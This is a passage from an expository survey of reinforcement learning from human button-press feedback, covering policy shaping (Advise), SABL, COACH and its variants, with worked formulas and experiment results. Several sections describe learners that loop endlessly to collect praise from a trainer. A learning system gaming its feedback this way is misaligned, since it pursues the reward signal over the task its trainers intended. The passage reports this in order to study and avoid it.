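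People can give graded feedback with only two buttons. In the maze experiments, Knox and Stone gave people one key for reward and one for punishment, and told them that pressing faster made the signal stronger. Three quick presses for a good turn therefore counted for more than one. But a program that treats faster pressing as stronger feedback also has to cope with people who press quickly out of habit.

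## Approval as evidence about the right action: policy shaping

TAMER learns to predict the feedback a person will give an action, including their mistakes. If a trainer presses the wrong button one time in five, a right action receives +0.6 on average instead of +1. The program can't distinguish this from a careful trainer giving +0.6 to an action they find fairly good. In policy shaping, the program uses each signal as evidence about which action is right, allows for how often the person is wrong, and changes its choice of action directly.

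*Policy Shaping* (Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues, 2013) introduced the term and an algorithm called Advise. The team included Isbell, who had worked on Cobot, and Thomaz, who had worked on Sophie's Kitchen. Both programs turned approval into a reward, which requires the designer to decide how many points "yes, that's right" is worth. Designers had usually picked that number by hand for each task, but Advise doesn't need it.

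### From signals to a probability

Advise has a single setting, C, which is the probability that a signal is correct. A person with a C of 0.8 says "right" after 80% of right actions and "wrong" after 80% of wrong ones. Griffith and colleagues assume that the person knows the right answer and that errors creep in between what the person means and what the program receives. For each action in each state, the program keeps a count, Δ, of the "right" signals minus the "wrong" ones. The probability that the action is right is then

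C^Δ / (C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ)

This follows from Bayes' rule. If the action is right, the likelihood of u "right" signals and v "wrong" ones is proportional to C^u (1 − C)^v. If it is wrong, the exponents swap. Each pair of opposite signals multiplies both likelihoods by the same factor and so cancels out, which means five "right" and three "wrong" signals count as much as two "right" ones. With no signals, the probability that the action is right is 0.5.

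At C = 0.8 and Δ = 2, the formula gives 0.64/(0.64 + 0.04), or 0.94. If only 55% of a person's signals are correct, "right" has to lead "wrong" by 14 presses to reach the same probability, and at C = 0.5 the signals have no effect. The action-signalling learner that Ho and his colleagues used in their garden experiments does the same calculation for full-strength signals, with C = 0.88.

### Combining approval with experience

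The robot also learns from the task's own reward. Griffith and colleagues used Bayesian Q-learning, a version of Q-learning that stores a range of plausible values for each action instead of one estimate. The program repeatedly draws a random value from each action's range and records which action has the highest value. If an action has the highest value in 30% of the draws, its probability of being the best is 0.3, based on the robot's experience. The program multiplies this probability by the one from the person's signals and rescales the products to add up to 1. Multiplying is correct if the errors in the two sources are independent.

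Suppose the kitchen robot can grip a cup by the handle or by the rim. From its own experience, it gives the handle a probability of 0.3 and the rim 0.7. The person has approved of the handle twice and never commented on the rim, so their feedback gives 0.94 for the handle and 0.5 for the rim. Multiplying the two numbers for each grip gives 0.28 and 0.35, which rescale to 0.45 and 0.55. Approval has raised the handle's probability from 0.3 to 0.45, but the robot still prefers the rim.

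More praise for the handle would barely change this. The rim stays at 0.5 while nobody judges it, and the handle can't rise above 1, so praise can at most double the handle's odds, which would bring its final probability to 0.46. A single "wrong" for the rim would do more, lowering the rim from 0.5 to 0.2 and raising the handle's final probability to 0.67.

This calculation allows both grips to be right. For their experiments, Griffith and colleagues assumed instead that the person has only one right action in mind in each state. Praise for the handle is then also evidence against the rim, and the weight of an action a becomes

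C^Δ(a) × (1 − C)^(sum of Δ for all the other actions)

The handle's weight is 0.64 and the rim's is 0.04, which rescale to 0.94 and 0.06. After multiplying by experience, the handle has a probability of 0.87. The same two presses therefore leave the handle slightly behind or far ahead, depending on whether the designer assumes only one right answer.

Experience can outweigh approval under either assumption. As the robot practises, the ranges narrow and the probability from experience can get close to 0 or 1, while the evidence from approval grows only when the person presses a button. If practice has reduced the handle's probability to 0.01, two approvals raise it only to 0.14, even under the assumption that just one action is right. This protects the robot from a mistaken teacher. In a state the robot has hardly tried, experience favours no action strongly, so the person's signals determine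 the choice. Knox and Stone had to make the influence of approval fade on a fixed schedule, whereas in Advise the balance shifts automatically as evidence accumulates.

One of the paper's reviewers at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, objected that counting signals still converts them into values. Δ is such a value, but the program uses it only to choose between actions in the current state, so it can't lead the program to repeat a loop of actions to collect praise.

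### Tests with a simulated teacher

Griffith and colleagues tested Advise on two small video games. In Pac-Man, the player had to eat two pellets on a 5-by-5 grid while avoiding a ghost. In Frogger, the player had to cross a 4-by-4 grid with two cars and two water hazards. The player gained 500 points for winning, lost 500 for losing, and lost 1 for each step. A simulated teacher judged the moves, so the researchers could control how often it responded and how often it was right.

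They compared Advise with three of the methods Knox and Stone had tried for combining approval with a task reward. The table gives the total reward over 300 games as a share of the maximum possible, with zero set at the result of the same learner without a teacher. A negative number means the learner earned less reward with the teacher than without one. The first number in each cell is for Pac-Man and the second is for Frogger.

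| Method | Always responds, always right | Always responds, right 55% of the time | Responds 10% of the time, always right | Responds 50% of the time, right 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advise | 0.77 / 0.45 | −0.01 / 0.02 | 0.21 / 0.16 | 0.13 / 0.22 |
| Approval added to action values when choosing | 0.58 / 0.16 | −0.33 / 0.05 | 0.16 / 0.04 | 0.25 / 0.09 |
| Approval decides, with a fading probability | 0.34 / 0.07 | −2.87 / −0.32 | 0.01 / 0.02 | −0.18 / 0.01 |
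| Approval added to the reward | 0.54 / 0.11 | −0.47 / 0 | 0.14 / 0.03 | 0.17 / 0.05 |

(Griffith and colleagues print the settings for the two middle cases the wrong way round in their own table, as their text and learning curves show.)

Advise gained most from a perfect teacher and lost almost nothing with one that was barely better than chance. The method that added approval to the reward fell into the same kind of loops described in the previous section. In Frogger, it looped endlessly when "right" was worth more than 1 point. In Pac-Man, it moved back and forth between two squares until the ghost came near.

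The comparison favoured Advise in one respect, because Advise was given the true value of C. The researchers tuned the other methods for the perfect teacher and kept those settings throughout. When they tried other settings for the method that adds approval to action values, no single setting suited every teacher. In Pac-Man, making "right" worth 1,000 points improved performance with a teacher who was right 80% of the time but seriously harmed it with one who was right 55% of the time.

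Griffith and colleagues also gave Advise wrong values of C. With a teacher who was right 80% of the time, a setting of 0.55 wasted nearly all of the feedback. A setting of 1.0 sped up learning in these games, even though at that setting a single mistaken "wrong" rules out an action permanently. They warn that overestimating C can lead to a worse policy, especially when signals are rare.

In a larger version of Frogger, with 33,360 states, Advise still helped, but the other three methods made almost no difference. Their settings for how quickly approval gains and loses influence suited the small game, and the robot needed far longer to learn the large one.

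The researchers also made sure that the simulated teacher fitted the assumption of a single right answer perfectly. Where several moves were equally good, they took 10 points off all but one. Real tasks aren't adjusted in this way, and a person may well approve of both grips.

### People judging Pac-Man

Cederborg, Grover and colleagues (2015), in *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers*, tested the method with 26 volunteers. They set C to 0.7 and used the version of the formula that allows several right actions. Each volunteer played Pac-Man for five minutes and then watched films of the game, pressing "c" for a correct action and "b" for a bad one. Pac-Man paused after every move, so there was little doubt about which move a signal referred to. Everyone judged the same moves, so differences in the results had to come from the judgements.

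The researchers then gave each person's judgements to a Q-learning program, which played 1,000 games. They compared these programs with one that had no teacher and one with a simulated teacher. The simulated teacher was programmed with one strategy that always won, and approved only moves from that strategy. The table shows the average score on two boards.

| Source of the judgements | First board | Second board |
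|---|---|---|
| No teacher | 426 | 354 |
| Simulated teacher | 444 | 372 |
| People, no instructions about silence | 462 | 413 |
| People, told that silence means "no mistake" | 447 | 371 |
| People, told that silence means "could have done better" | 459 | 410 |

Cederborg and colleagues expected people to do worse than the simulated teacher, but people did better. The simulated teacher often rejected moves that would also have won the game, whereas people accepted several good strategies. It also gave no feedback on situations it had not met in its own training, so it may have given less feedback than people did. The result shows that people can be more useful than a narrow expert, but it does not show that they make few mistakes.

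The published margins of error are very small, about 1 point for the people without instructions on the first board, because they were calculated as if the 780 runs of the program were independent. Those runs came from only 26 people. If all the variation in scores came from differences between people, the margins would be about 6 points on the first board and 22 on the second. Even with those margins, the lead over the simulated teacher would hold. The effect of the instructions is less certain, because only 13 people received each set.

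The volunteers watched films of the researchers' own games. Most moves in these games were better than random, and some of the games were won. The volunteers never trained a program that was learning as they watched. Someone watching a beginner would have to judge more mistakes in less time.

### What silence means

Advise ignores silence. But Cederborg's volunteers were silent after about 30% of moves, and their silences may have carried information. The researchers therefore reran the program on the same judgements, counting every silence as either "correct" or "bad". Counting silence as "correct" improved learning on both boards. It worked better than counting it as "bad" even for people who had been told that silence would mean "could have done better".

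This might mean that people are naturally silent when they are satisfied. However, the moves in the films were good on the whole, so any rule that counted more of them as correct would have helped, whatever the volunteers meant by saying nothing. When Cederborg and colleagues tried two sets of invented judgements, one that called every move correct and one that called every move bad, the set with only approval worked significantly better.

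A program could instead learn what silence means from each teacher. Loftin, MacGlashan and colleagues, in *A Strategy-Aware Technique for Learning Behaviors from Discrete Human Feedback*, describe a teacher with three numbers. The probability of misjudging an action is ε. The probability of staying silent after an action that seems right is μ+, and after one that seems wrong it is μ−. The probability of silence after a right action is then

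(1 − ε)μ+ + εμ−

and after a wrong action it is

εμ+ + (1 − ε)μ−

Someone who mostly rewards has a low μ+ and a high μ−, and someone who mostly punishes has the opposite. With ε at 0.05, and starting from a probability of 0.5 that an action is right, one silence has these effects:

| Teacher's habit | μ+ | μ− | Silence after a right action | Silence after a wrong action | Probability that the action is right, given silence |
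|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards and punishes | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Mostly rewards | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.14 | 0.86 | 0.14 |
| Mostly punishes | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.86 | 0.14 | 0.86 |

An explicit "good" raises the probability to 0.95 for all three teachers, and only the meaning of silence depends on the teacher's habit. Advise corresponds to the teacher in the first row, whose silence is not evidence either way.

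### Learning the teacher's habits together with the task

Loftin and colleagues call their basic algorithm SABL, for Strategy-Aware Bayesian Learning. A designer has to tell it the teacher's habit in advance. A second version, I-SABL, infers the habit during training. Once explicit signals have shown which action is right in a few situations, the program can look back at how often the teacher was silent after right and wrong actions there. It then uses that habit to interpret silences elsewhere, which gives it a better estimate of the task, and so on until the two estimates stop changing. In each situation, the program ends up choosing the action with the highest value of

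α × ("good" signals − "bad" signals) + β × silences

Here α is positive, and β is positive for a teacher who mostly punishes, negative for one who mostly rewards, and zero when silence is equally likely after right and wrong actions.

To test the algorithms with people, Loftin and colleagues set up an online game in which a cartoon dog guarded a field. A rat arrived every two seconds from one of 12 points, and the dog had to run towards the correct side out of four. The first study compared SABL, set to expect both rewards and punishments, with two programs that treated feedback as a number. One ignored silence, as TAMER does, and the other counted it as zero, as Cobot did. The dog learned the right response to all 12 points in 53% of sessions with SABL, 17% with the program that ignored silence, and 19% with the one that counted it as zero.

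This is good evidence for the probabilistic approach, but the programs also differed in how they handled repeated signals. SABL used only the last signal a person gave for each action, so people could correct a mistake, while the numerical programs added up all the signals.

In the second study, I-SABL reached a perfect score in 50% of sessions and SABL in only 23%. SABL did worse than before because this study included more dog trainers, who tend to reward good behaviour and ignore mistakes, and SABL learned nothing from their silences. I-SABL's advantage appeared only late in training, as expected, since it needs some explicit signals before it can interpret silence.

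In tests with simulated teachers, SABL did worse when it assumed the wrong teaching habit. The task was to work out which of 192 possible goals and rules a teacher had in mind on a 15-by-15 grid. With a teacher who mostly punished, SABL needed 51 steps when given the teacher's habit and 191 when set to assume equal rewards and punishments. When set to assume a teacher who mostly rewarded, it failed in most runs, because it counted silence as criticism although this teacher stayed silent when satisfied. I-SABL was not given the habit and needed 76 steps and only about 15 explicit signals.

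This offers a way to deal with Cobot's satisfied users, whose silence could have counted in favour of what Cobot was doing. But neither SABL nor I-SABL accounts for a teacher who has stopped watching, so either could treat that teacher's silence as approval.

How common each habit is depends on who is teaching. Loftin, Peng and colleagues (2015), in *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback*, count 227 sessions from the two studies above, where many of the teachers came from dog-training groups. Teachers mostly rewarded in 125 sessions, both rewarded and punished in 93, mostly punished in 6 and were largely silent in 3. Paid workers recruited online combined reward and punishment in 86% of 519 sessions and mostly rewarded in only 11%. Replacing the dog with a robot, a snake or an arrow made no clear difference. A designer therefore shouldn't build one group's habit into a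 robot that another group will teach.

### How reliable is the teacher?

Loftin and colleagues also measured how often explicit signals were wrong. The error rate was 8.5% (a C of about 0.92) in the two volunteer studies and 3.4% (a C of about 0.97) in one of the studies with paid workers. The students who judged Bignold's fast-changing simulated car were right only about half the time. C therefore depends on the person, the task and its speed, so a designer can't measure it once and reuse it.

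C can also change within a session. One of the dog's trainers reported hitting the wrong buttons at first, and another had trouble with timing. Habits can change too, but usually don't. In the first volunteer study, people kept to one habit in 84.7% of sessions, and in 6.9% they went from mostly rewarding to both rewarding and punishing. Loftin and colleagues suggest that these people started punishing mistakes once the dog was mostly right. I-SABL assumes that the habit stays the same. It infers when a teacher tends to stay silent, but takes the error rate ε as given.

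The assumption that errors are independent is more damaging. Cederborg and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that a person who misjudges an action once may be more likely to misjudge it again. If the person who approves of the pot that blocks the dishwasher's spray arm does so ten times, Advise at C = 0.8 treats this as ten separate pieces of evidence, and its estimate of the probability that the position is right rises to 0.999999. The person has made one error and repeated it, whereas ten independent errors in a row would have a probability of about one in ten million.

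Repeated disapproval of a good action is worse still, because the robot almost stops choosing that action and so collects neither the reward nor the new signals that could correct the mistake. Griffith and colleagues reason that with enough feedback a robot will settle on the right action, provided C isn't 0.5, but this doesn't hold if the teacher has a fixed misconception. Anticipatory rewards also cause repeated errors, because Advise credits them to the previous action.

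A single C also gives "good" and "bad" the same weight, although people praise more readily than they criticise. Imagine a teacher who says "good" after 95% of right actions but also after half of the wrong ones. This teacher's praise favours an action by about 2 to 1, while criticism counts against it by 10 to 1. If right and wrong actions are equally common, 72.5% of the signals are correct, and a program with C set to that value would weigh both at about 2.6 to 1, giving too much weight to praise and too little to criticism. Two separate error rates would solve this.

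Griffith and colleagues suggested estimating C while the person teaches. If errors are independent, two signals about the same action disagree with probability 2C(1 − C), which is 0.32 for a person who is right 80% of the time and close to 0.5 for one who is guessing. A program could therefore estimate C by counting how often the person contradicts themselves. However, the person with the pot never does, so they would look perfectly reliable. Detecting that kind of error requires an outside check, such as whether the dishes come out clean.

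Six years after Advise, Zhang and colleagues still listed as future research a method that identifies the type of feedback during training or works with every type. *Pref-GUIDE* (2025) deals with a related problem, a teacher's changing standards. Another option is to let people tell a program in words what to do, as Krening and Feigh (2019) did in *Newtonian Action Advice*. In their experiment with human teachers, this could earn the program more reward than policy shaping and leave people less frustrated.

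## Approval as a comparison with current behaviour: COACH

People may judge a robot's action by comparing it with what the robot usually does, much as parents clap at a toddler's first wobbly step but not at a wobbly step from a ten-year-old. If so, "good" means "better than before", and the same action can earn praise early in training and criticism later. Policy shaping instead assumes that a person has a fixed idea of the right action, so the same action should earn the same judgement throughout training.

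### The same step from three dogs

MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, tested this with people recruited online. Each person trained a virtual dog to walk to a yellow tile as fast as possible without crossing green ones. The researchers told people that their dog already had some training and was "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task, and showed them examples of each. A bad dog walked straight through the green tiles, and a good dog took the shortest route around them. An alright dog also avoided the green tiles but took a longer route, which began with a step to the left.

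After every step, people responded on a slider from −50 to +50, with labels ranging from a mild electric shock to treats, and "do nothing" at zero. Training lasted three rounds, and the dog's behaviour was scripted. It was bad, alright or good in the first two rounds, depending on the group, and alright for everyone in the third. The researchers compared responses to the first step of the third round, which was identical in all three groups.

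| Dog's first two rounds | Third round | Mean response | Median response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | Better than before | +9.8 | +24 |
| Alright | Same as before | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good | Worse than before | −10.8 | −18 |

People whose dog had behaved badly responded more positively than either of the other groups (p < 0.01 for both comparisons). Everyone had already trained for two rounds, so fatigue can't explain the difference.

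MacGlashan and colleagues don't give the number of participants, though their test results are consistent with groups of roughly 20. The evidence that people praised the improved dog is weaker than the evidence that the groups differed, because the result only just passed a one-sided test at the 5% level and would have failed a two-sided one. The labels may also have contributed to the difference between groups, since people who had read that their dog was "bad" may have expected less of it whatever it did.

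### Advantage

MacGlashan and colleagues model this kind of feedback as an advantage, which is how much better an action is than the robot's current average behaviour in that state:

A(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s)

V(s) is the value of the current policy in state s. It is the average of the action values there, weighted by how often the robot chooses each action:

V(s) = Σ π(a|s) Q(s,a)

Suppose the kitchen robot can grip a cup by the rim, the body or the handle, and these grips have action values of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9. Their advantages depend on the robot's habits:

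| Robot's current habit | V(s) | Advantage of rim | Advantage of body | Advantage of handle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost always the rim | 0.2 | 0 | +0.3 | +0.7 |
| Each grip equally often | 0.53 | −0.33 | −0.03 | +0.37 |
| Almost always the handle | 0.9 | −0.7 | −0.4 | 0 |

Gripping the body is an improvement for a robot that always grabs the rim, but a step back for one that has learned to use the handle. The advantage of using the handle shrinks to zero as the robot adopts it. A person whose signals followed this model would therefore praise the robot less as it improved, and would eventually respond only to mistakes. This would explain the decline in signals from Cobot's most committed users.

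Professional animal trainers learn to give feedback this way. MacGlashan and colleagues list three strategies these trainers use: reducing praise as a behaviour becomes reliable, giving more praise for a bigger improvement, and rewarding an imperfect action until the animal can do better. Reducing praise saves the trainer effort and means nobody has to decide when training ends and normal use begins.

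However, the dog experiment supports the general idea better than it supports this formula. A dog that had always been alright was doing what it usually did, so its step had an advantage of about zero, yet people punished it. Under the formula, the dog that had got worse should have received the most negative response, but its average was slightly less negative than the unchanged dog's (the difference was not significant). People may have been comparing the dog with the goal as well as with its past, or losing patience with a dog that hadn't changed after two rounds of feedback.

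Trainers also commonly give more praise than punishment, which doesn't fit the idea that their feedback is an advantage. The advantages in any state add up to zero when weighted by how often the robot takes each action, so a person who sent exact advantages would give as much punishment as reward on average, which few trainers do. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a review, still calls an advantage a more appropriate description of human feedback than a reward, and cites the 2017 paper for this. Advantage is probably the better approximation, but people don't follow it closely.

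### From an advantage to a learning rule

MacGlashan and colleagues based their algorithm, Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans (COACH), on a standard type of reinforcement learner called an actor-critic. The actor is the policy, and the critic estimates how much better or worse each step went than expected. COACH replaces the critic with the person's signal.

The policy depends on a set of numbers, θ, that determine the probability of each action. To earn more reward, the program should change θ in the direction that raises the expected total reward fastest. A standard result in reinforcement learning gives this direction as

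Σ d(s) Σ Q(s,a) ∇π(a|s)

The first sum runs over states and the second over actions. Here d(s) is how often the robot visits state s, with later visits counting for less, and ∇π(a|s) is the change in θ that makes action a more likely.

A robot can't try every action in every state before each update, but it can learn from the actions it takes. Since ∇π equals π∇log π, and the robot already takes each action with probability π, the program can change θ by α Q(s,a) ∇log π(a|s) after each step. Averaged over many steps, these changes follow the policy gradient.

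Subtracting V(s) from Q(s,a) doesn't alter that average. The probabilities of all the actions always add up to 1, so any change in θ that raises some of them must lower others by the same amount, and the terms with V(s) cancel out. The program can therefore use the advantage in place of the action value. COACH then replaces the advantage with the human signal, f:

θ ← θ + α f ∇log π(a|s)

Suppose the robot has two grips to choose from and keeps a preference for each, both starting at 0. A softmax rule turns preferences into probabilities by raising e to the power of each preference and dividing by the total, so each grip begins with a probability of 0.50. The robot chooses the handle and the person presses "good". Under the softmax rule, ∇log π is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 for the chosen grip and −0.5 for the other. With α = 0.5 and f = +1, the preference for the handle rises to 0.25 and the other falls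 to −0.25. The handle's new probability is

e^0.25 / (e^0.25 + e^(−0.25)) = 0.62

A second "good" for the handle would raise it to 0.71. If the person had pressed "bad" the first time, it would have fallen to 0.38. Silence would have left it at 0.50, so COACH keeps what it has learned when a satisfied person stops responding.

The cancellation also makes COACH tolerant of people who are generous with praise. If someone adds 0.3 to every judgement in a state, the extra praise has no effect on average, because it doesn't depend on the action. This holds only if the robot chooses actions at random according to its probabilities and the person is equally likely to comment on each action.

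COACH's main weakness is that a policy is hard to change once one action has a probability close to 1. If the handle has a probability of 0.99, ∇log π for choosing it is only 0.01, and one "bad" lowers the probability to 0.9899. It would take about 100 "bad" signals to lower it to 0.50. This is awkward because COACH was designed for people whose standards rise, and they will eventually punish actions they used to praise.

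### Three programs and three kinds of feedback

MacGlashan and colleagues compared COACH with TAMER and Q-learning on a simulated grid of 8 by 5 squares. The start and the goal were at opposite ends of one edge, and the program had to avoid the six squares between them. Simulated teachers gave each program one of three kinds of feedback, and the researchers repeated each combination of program and feedback 99 times.

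| Feedback | Q-learning | TAMER | COACH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task: +5 at the goal, −1 on a forbidden square, otherwise 0 | Learned fastest | Could fail to learn | Poor without an eligibility trace; reasonable with one |
| Action: the same, plus +1 for every correct step | Poor, because it looped to collect praise | Best | Nearly as good as TAMER |
| Improvement: the action's advantage under the current policy | 14% of runs still failing after 100 rounds | Very poor at first; 29% of runs never improved | Best |

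Each program did best with the feedback it was designed for. COACH worked with the widest range of feedback, though it needed the trace (a fading record of recent actions) to handle task feedback.

The last row favours COACH more than a real trainer would. The simulated teacher read the learner's policy directly and calculated an exact advantage after every step, whereas a person can only guess the policy by watching. The version of TAMER tested was also unusual. According to the published update rule, it added up all the signals for an action, so it could not lower a prediction when later praise was weaker than expected. Its poor result is therefore weak evidence about the usual version, which learns to predict the next signal.

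### A robot, a ball and one trainer

The researchers also used COACH to train a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot that chose one of five movements every 33 milliseconds based on a camera image. One of them did all the training, using a Nintendo Wii controller with buttons for +1, +4 and −1. The robot learned five behaviours, each in less than two minutes: following a ball, hiding from it, keeping a certain distance from it, going back and forth between the ball and a cylinder, and driving to the cylinder.

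The trainer taught the last of these with a lure. Once the robot had learned to follow the ball, the trainer used the ball to lead it to the cylinder and pressed +4, which applied praise to a much longer stretch of behaviour than the other buttons did. With +1 or −1, an action's share of the signal halved every 0.45 seconds after the robot took it, whereas with +4 it took almost four minutes to halve. The robot afterwards drove to the cylinder without the ball.

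TAMER learned the three simpler behaviours but failed at the two that combined several steps, and it tended to forget earlier lessons. MacGlashan and colleagues deliberately caused this forgetting by teaching the robot two behaviours in turn. They first taught it to stay still in front of the ball by pressing "good" many times in quick succession, which TAMER counted as one strong signal. They then taught it to drive forward when it saw the cylinder. With both objects in view, the robot correctly stayed still, but after they praised it for this with a single press, it drove forward.

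Suppose TAMER predicts approval of 5 for staying and 4 for driving. If the robot stays and receives a single "good", worth 1, a learning rate of 0.3 lowers the prediction for staying to 5 + 0.3 × (1 − 5) = 3.8, below the prediction for driving. Praise that is weaker than predicted therefore counts against an action in TAMER. COACH doesn't compare praise with a prediction, so any praise makes the action more likely. This difference matters if people praise a good action less warmly once it has become routine. With a "good" button that always sends +1, TAMER's prediction would stay at or below 1, and further praise couldn't lower it.

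These demonstrations show that COACH can work on a physical robot, but not how well it would suit other people, because there was only one trainer, who knew the algorithm. The researchers also used a variant that changed the preferences directly, without the factor that makes a near-certain policy so slow to change. With this variant, the example of the two grips would need about ten presses of "bad" instead of 100. But praise no longer cancels out, so a generous trainer would strengthen whatever the robot already does most often.

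### Deep COACH

The TurtleBot relied on image features the researchers had designed for the ball and the cylinder. Deep COACH, the version that Arumugam and colleagues built for Minecraft, used a neural network to choose actions from the raw image. Before training, part of the network learned to compress and reconstruct 10,000 images of the room, so human feedback only had to teach the network which action to take. Two of the researchers were the trainers.

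In one task, the program had to walk to a gold block in the middle of a room. In the other, it had to keep walking clockwise around the edge. The trainers taught Deep COACH both tasks within 10 to 15 minutes, using fewer than 100 signals. Deep TAMER also learned to reach the block, but it often stopped while circling the room and sometimes forgot the task permanently. Deep COACH had lapses too but usually recovered. The results come from five runs of the first task and three of the second. Arumugam and colleagues left tests with non-experts to future work.

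The original COACH did badly in Minecraft. It sometimes became "locked" into repeating one action, and no amount of feedback could change this. Arumugam and colleagues suspect that its simple model used too few steps to get from a complex image to an action. Near-certain policies also respond slowly to feedback, which probably made the problem worse. Deep COACH includes a term that keeps the action probabilities close to even, so a few signals can change which action is most likely.

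The robot also always takes its most likely action, because random behaviour is hard for a person to judge. This makes it easier to train, but part of the theory no longer applies. Extra praise from a generous person cancels out only if the robot also tries other actions. If it always takes the most likely one, the praise just makes that action more likely still. The two trainers avoided this problem because most of their early signals were negative. They then sent fewer signals as the robot improved, as the advantage model predicts. But they had built the algorithm on that model, so their behaviour is poor evidence of how other people would train it.

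### When COACH converges

In *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021) asked what COACH would eventually learn from three kinds of consistent feedback. With reward feedback, the person reports the task's immediate reward for each action. With policy feedback, the person gives 1 if the action matches the policy they have in mind and 0 if it doesn't. With advantage feedback, the person reports the action's advantage.

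They conclude that COACH converges under reward and policy feedback, but to a poor policy, because it ignores the discount factor, γ. In their example, a robot can go left and collect 4 and then 10, or go right and collect 10 at once. Going left is worth 4 + 10γ, so it is better only if γ is above 0.6. COACH counts the later reward in full and goes left whatever γ is. They expect COACH to converge properly under advantage feedback, but they rely on the 2017 paper's argument for this.

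Shah and colleagues' version, E-COACH, multiplies each signal by γ^t, where t is the number of steps since the start of the round. It also keeps every action in the trace at full strength until the round ends, so each action receives credit for its own signal and all later ones. With reward feedback, these signals add up to the total discounted reward that followed the action, which on average is its action value. With advantage feedback, the later signals average zero because the advantages of the robot's own choices cancel out, leaving only the action's own advantage. Shah and colleagues prove that E-COACH converges under all three kinds of feedback, although the policy it settles on may be better only than similar ones.

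The proof for policy feedback assumes that a robot following the person's policy collects 1 + γ + γ² + … for ever, but the kitchen robot's task ends when the cup is in the dishwasher. Finishing earns 1 + γ, while endlessly picking the cup up and putting it back earns 1/(1 − γ²). At γ = 0.9, these come to 1.9 and 5.26, and looping earns more at any γ above about 0.62. E-COACH adds up later praise in the same way as a reward maximiser, so it could learn the loop.

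COACH can avoid this because its trace fades. With no trace, each signal affects only the action it refers to, so praise for the next step can't make a detour attractive. With a longer trace, robots can again learn to collect praise, unless the signals really are advantages. The simulations by Shah and colleagues don't resolve this. Q-learning did well with policy feedback in those simulations but had looped with similar feedback in the 2017 comparison. The two studies may have handled the end of the task differently.

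A proof of convergence also doesn't show how quickly the algorithm learns. It describes the result of unlimited feedback, but the people who trained Deep COACH stopped before giving 100 signals.

### Can one press carry an advantage?

A press of "good" or "bad" gives the direction of an advantage but not its size. *DQN-TAMER* (2018) defends binary feedback on the grounds that people find it difficult to give fine-grained scores, which require them to understand the task well and rate the robot objectively. *Learning Something from Nothing* adds that any conversion of words into numbers is arbitrary: if "ok" is worth +1, "good" could be +3 or +17.

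COACH's derivation requires the signal to match the advantage only on average, give or take an amount that is the same for every action in the state. A person with two buttons can achieve this by varying how often they press them. If "good" counts as 1 and an action has an advantage of 0.4, pressing "good" 40% of the time and staying silent otherwise gives the right average. Someone who praises a routine success less often therefore conveys that its advantage is smaller, without choosing a number. Multiplying all the signals by a constant has the same effect as changing α, so only the value of "good" relative to "bad" matters.

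Suppose instead that a person presses "good" for every improvement, however small. A robot that nearly always grips the rim would receive the same praise for gripping the body as for gripping the handle, although the handle's advantage is more than twice as large. It would use both grips more often until the body was no longer an improvement, and the person would then have to start punishing the robot for gripping the body. The robot could still end up using the handle, but it would take longer to get there. The bigger problem is that a "bad" for dropping the cup would count no more than one for gripping it slightly off centre.

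Graded ratings can also be inconsistent. In *Pref-GUIDE*, 50 people rated programs in real time, and stretches of behaviour that looked nearly identical received very different ratings at different moments. Changing standards or inattention would produce such variation, and COACH would treat it as a change in the action's advantage.

### What guidance does to the update

COACH's formula includes the action the robot took, but not one the person would like it to take. The player who praises the bowl just after Sophie has put down the spoon would therefore reinforce putting down the spoon. If that was one of two equally likely actions, COACH, at the same settings as before, would raise its probability from 0.50 to 0.62 and leave the probability of picking up the bowl unchanged.

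If the player would have praised the bowl whatever Sophie had just done, this error would average out, as a generous person's extra praise does. But players are more likely to suggest the bowl when Sophie is facing the shelf, which depends partly on what she has just done. Turning towards the shelf would gain some credit, which it deserves, but so would useless actions that left her facing it. The errors also cancel out only over many signals, and a program that learns from fewer than 100 may not get enough.

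The advantage model makes this loss especially serious. Guidance is most useful when a much better action is available and the robot hardly ever chooses it, which is when that action has its largest advantage. COACH can't learn about the action until the robot happens to try it. If the player could tell the program that they meant picking up the bowl, the program could apply the same formula to that action, and a single "good" would make the robot more likely to choose it.

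## Giving guidance its own channel

A player who wants Sophie to pick up the bowl needs a way to indicate it without the program mistaking the message for praise of her last action. After watching people play *Sophie's Kitchen*, Thomaz and Breazeal (2005) proposed three changes: a channel for guidance alongside feedback, behaviour that shows what the robot is considering, and a better response to errors. Sophie's gaze showed players what she was considering. The other two changes affect how the program uses a person's messages.

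### A second mouse button

In the modified game, the left mouse button still sends rewards. The right button draws a yellow square, which players place on an object to direct Sophie's attention to it. Players can no longer attach a reward to an object.

Thomaz divides each step of the program into a phase before the action and a phase after it:

1. Sophie waits 1.5 seconds. If the player clicks on an object with the right button, the program stores that object.
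2. After a click, the program picks at random among the available actions that involve the object. Without a click, it uses the action values to choose, as before.
3. Sophie carries out the action, and the player can send a reward for it.
4. The program updates the value of the action with the Q-learning rule, using the player's reward as r.

The click determines what Sophie tries but doesn't change any action value. She learns from the reward that follows. A player who wants Sophie to pick up the bowl after she has put the spoon back can now click on the bowl, wait for her to pick it up, and send +1. Leaving aside the small penalty for each step, this raises the value of picking up the bowl to 0.3 and leaves the value of putting down the spoon unchanged.

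Q-learning works well with this kind of steering. Its update uses the estimated value of the best action in the next state, so it doesn't matter whether the player or the program chooses the next action.

A click sometimes leaves Sophie only one possible action. When she faces the shelf with empty hands, for example, a click on the bowl can only make her pick it up. But if she is holding the flour in front of the bowl, a click on the flour lets her either put it down or pour it into the bowl, and the program picks between these at random, even if it has already learned which is better. Players can't guide her turns, because they can't click on places and Sophie doesn't respond to a click on an object she isn't facing. Ten of the 28 actions in Thomaz's recipe are turns, so she has to learn more than a third of the sequence without guidance.

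### Tests with an expert and with ordinary players

Thomaz first measured what guidance could achieve under ideal conditions. She trained Sophie from scratch 20 times herself, on an easier version of the task that left out the stirring. In ten sessions she rewarded or punished every action. In the other ten she did the same but also clicked on the right object at every opportunity.

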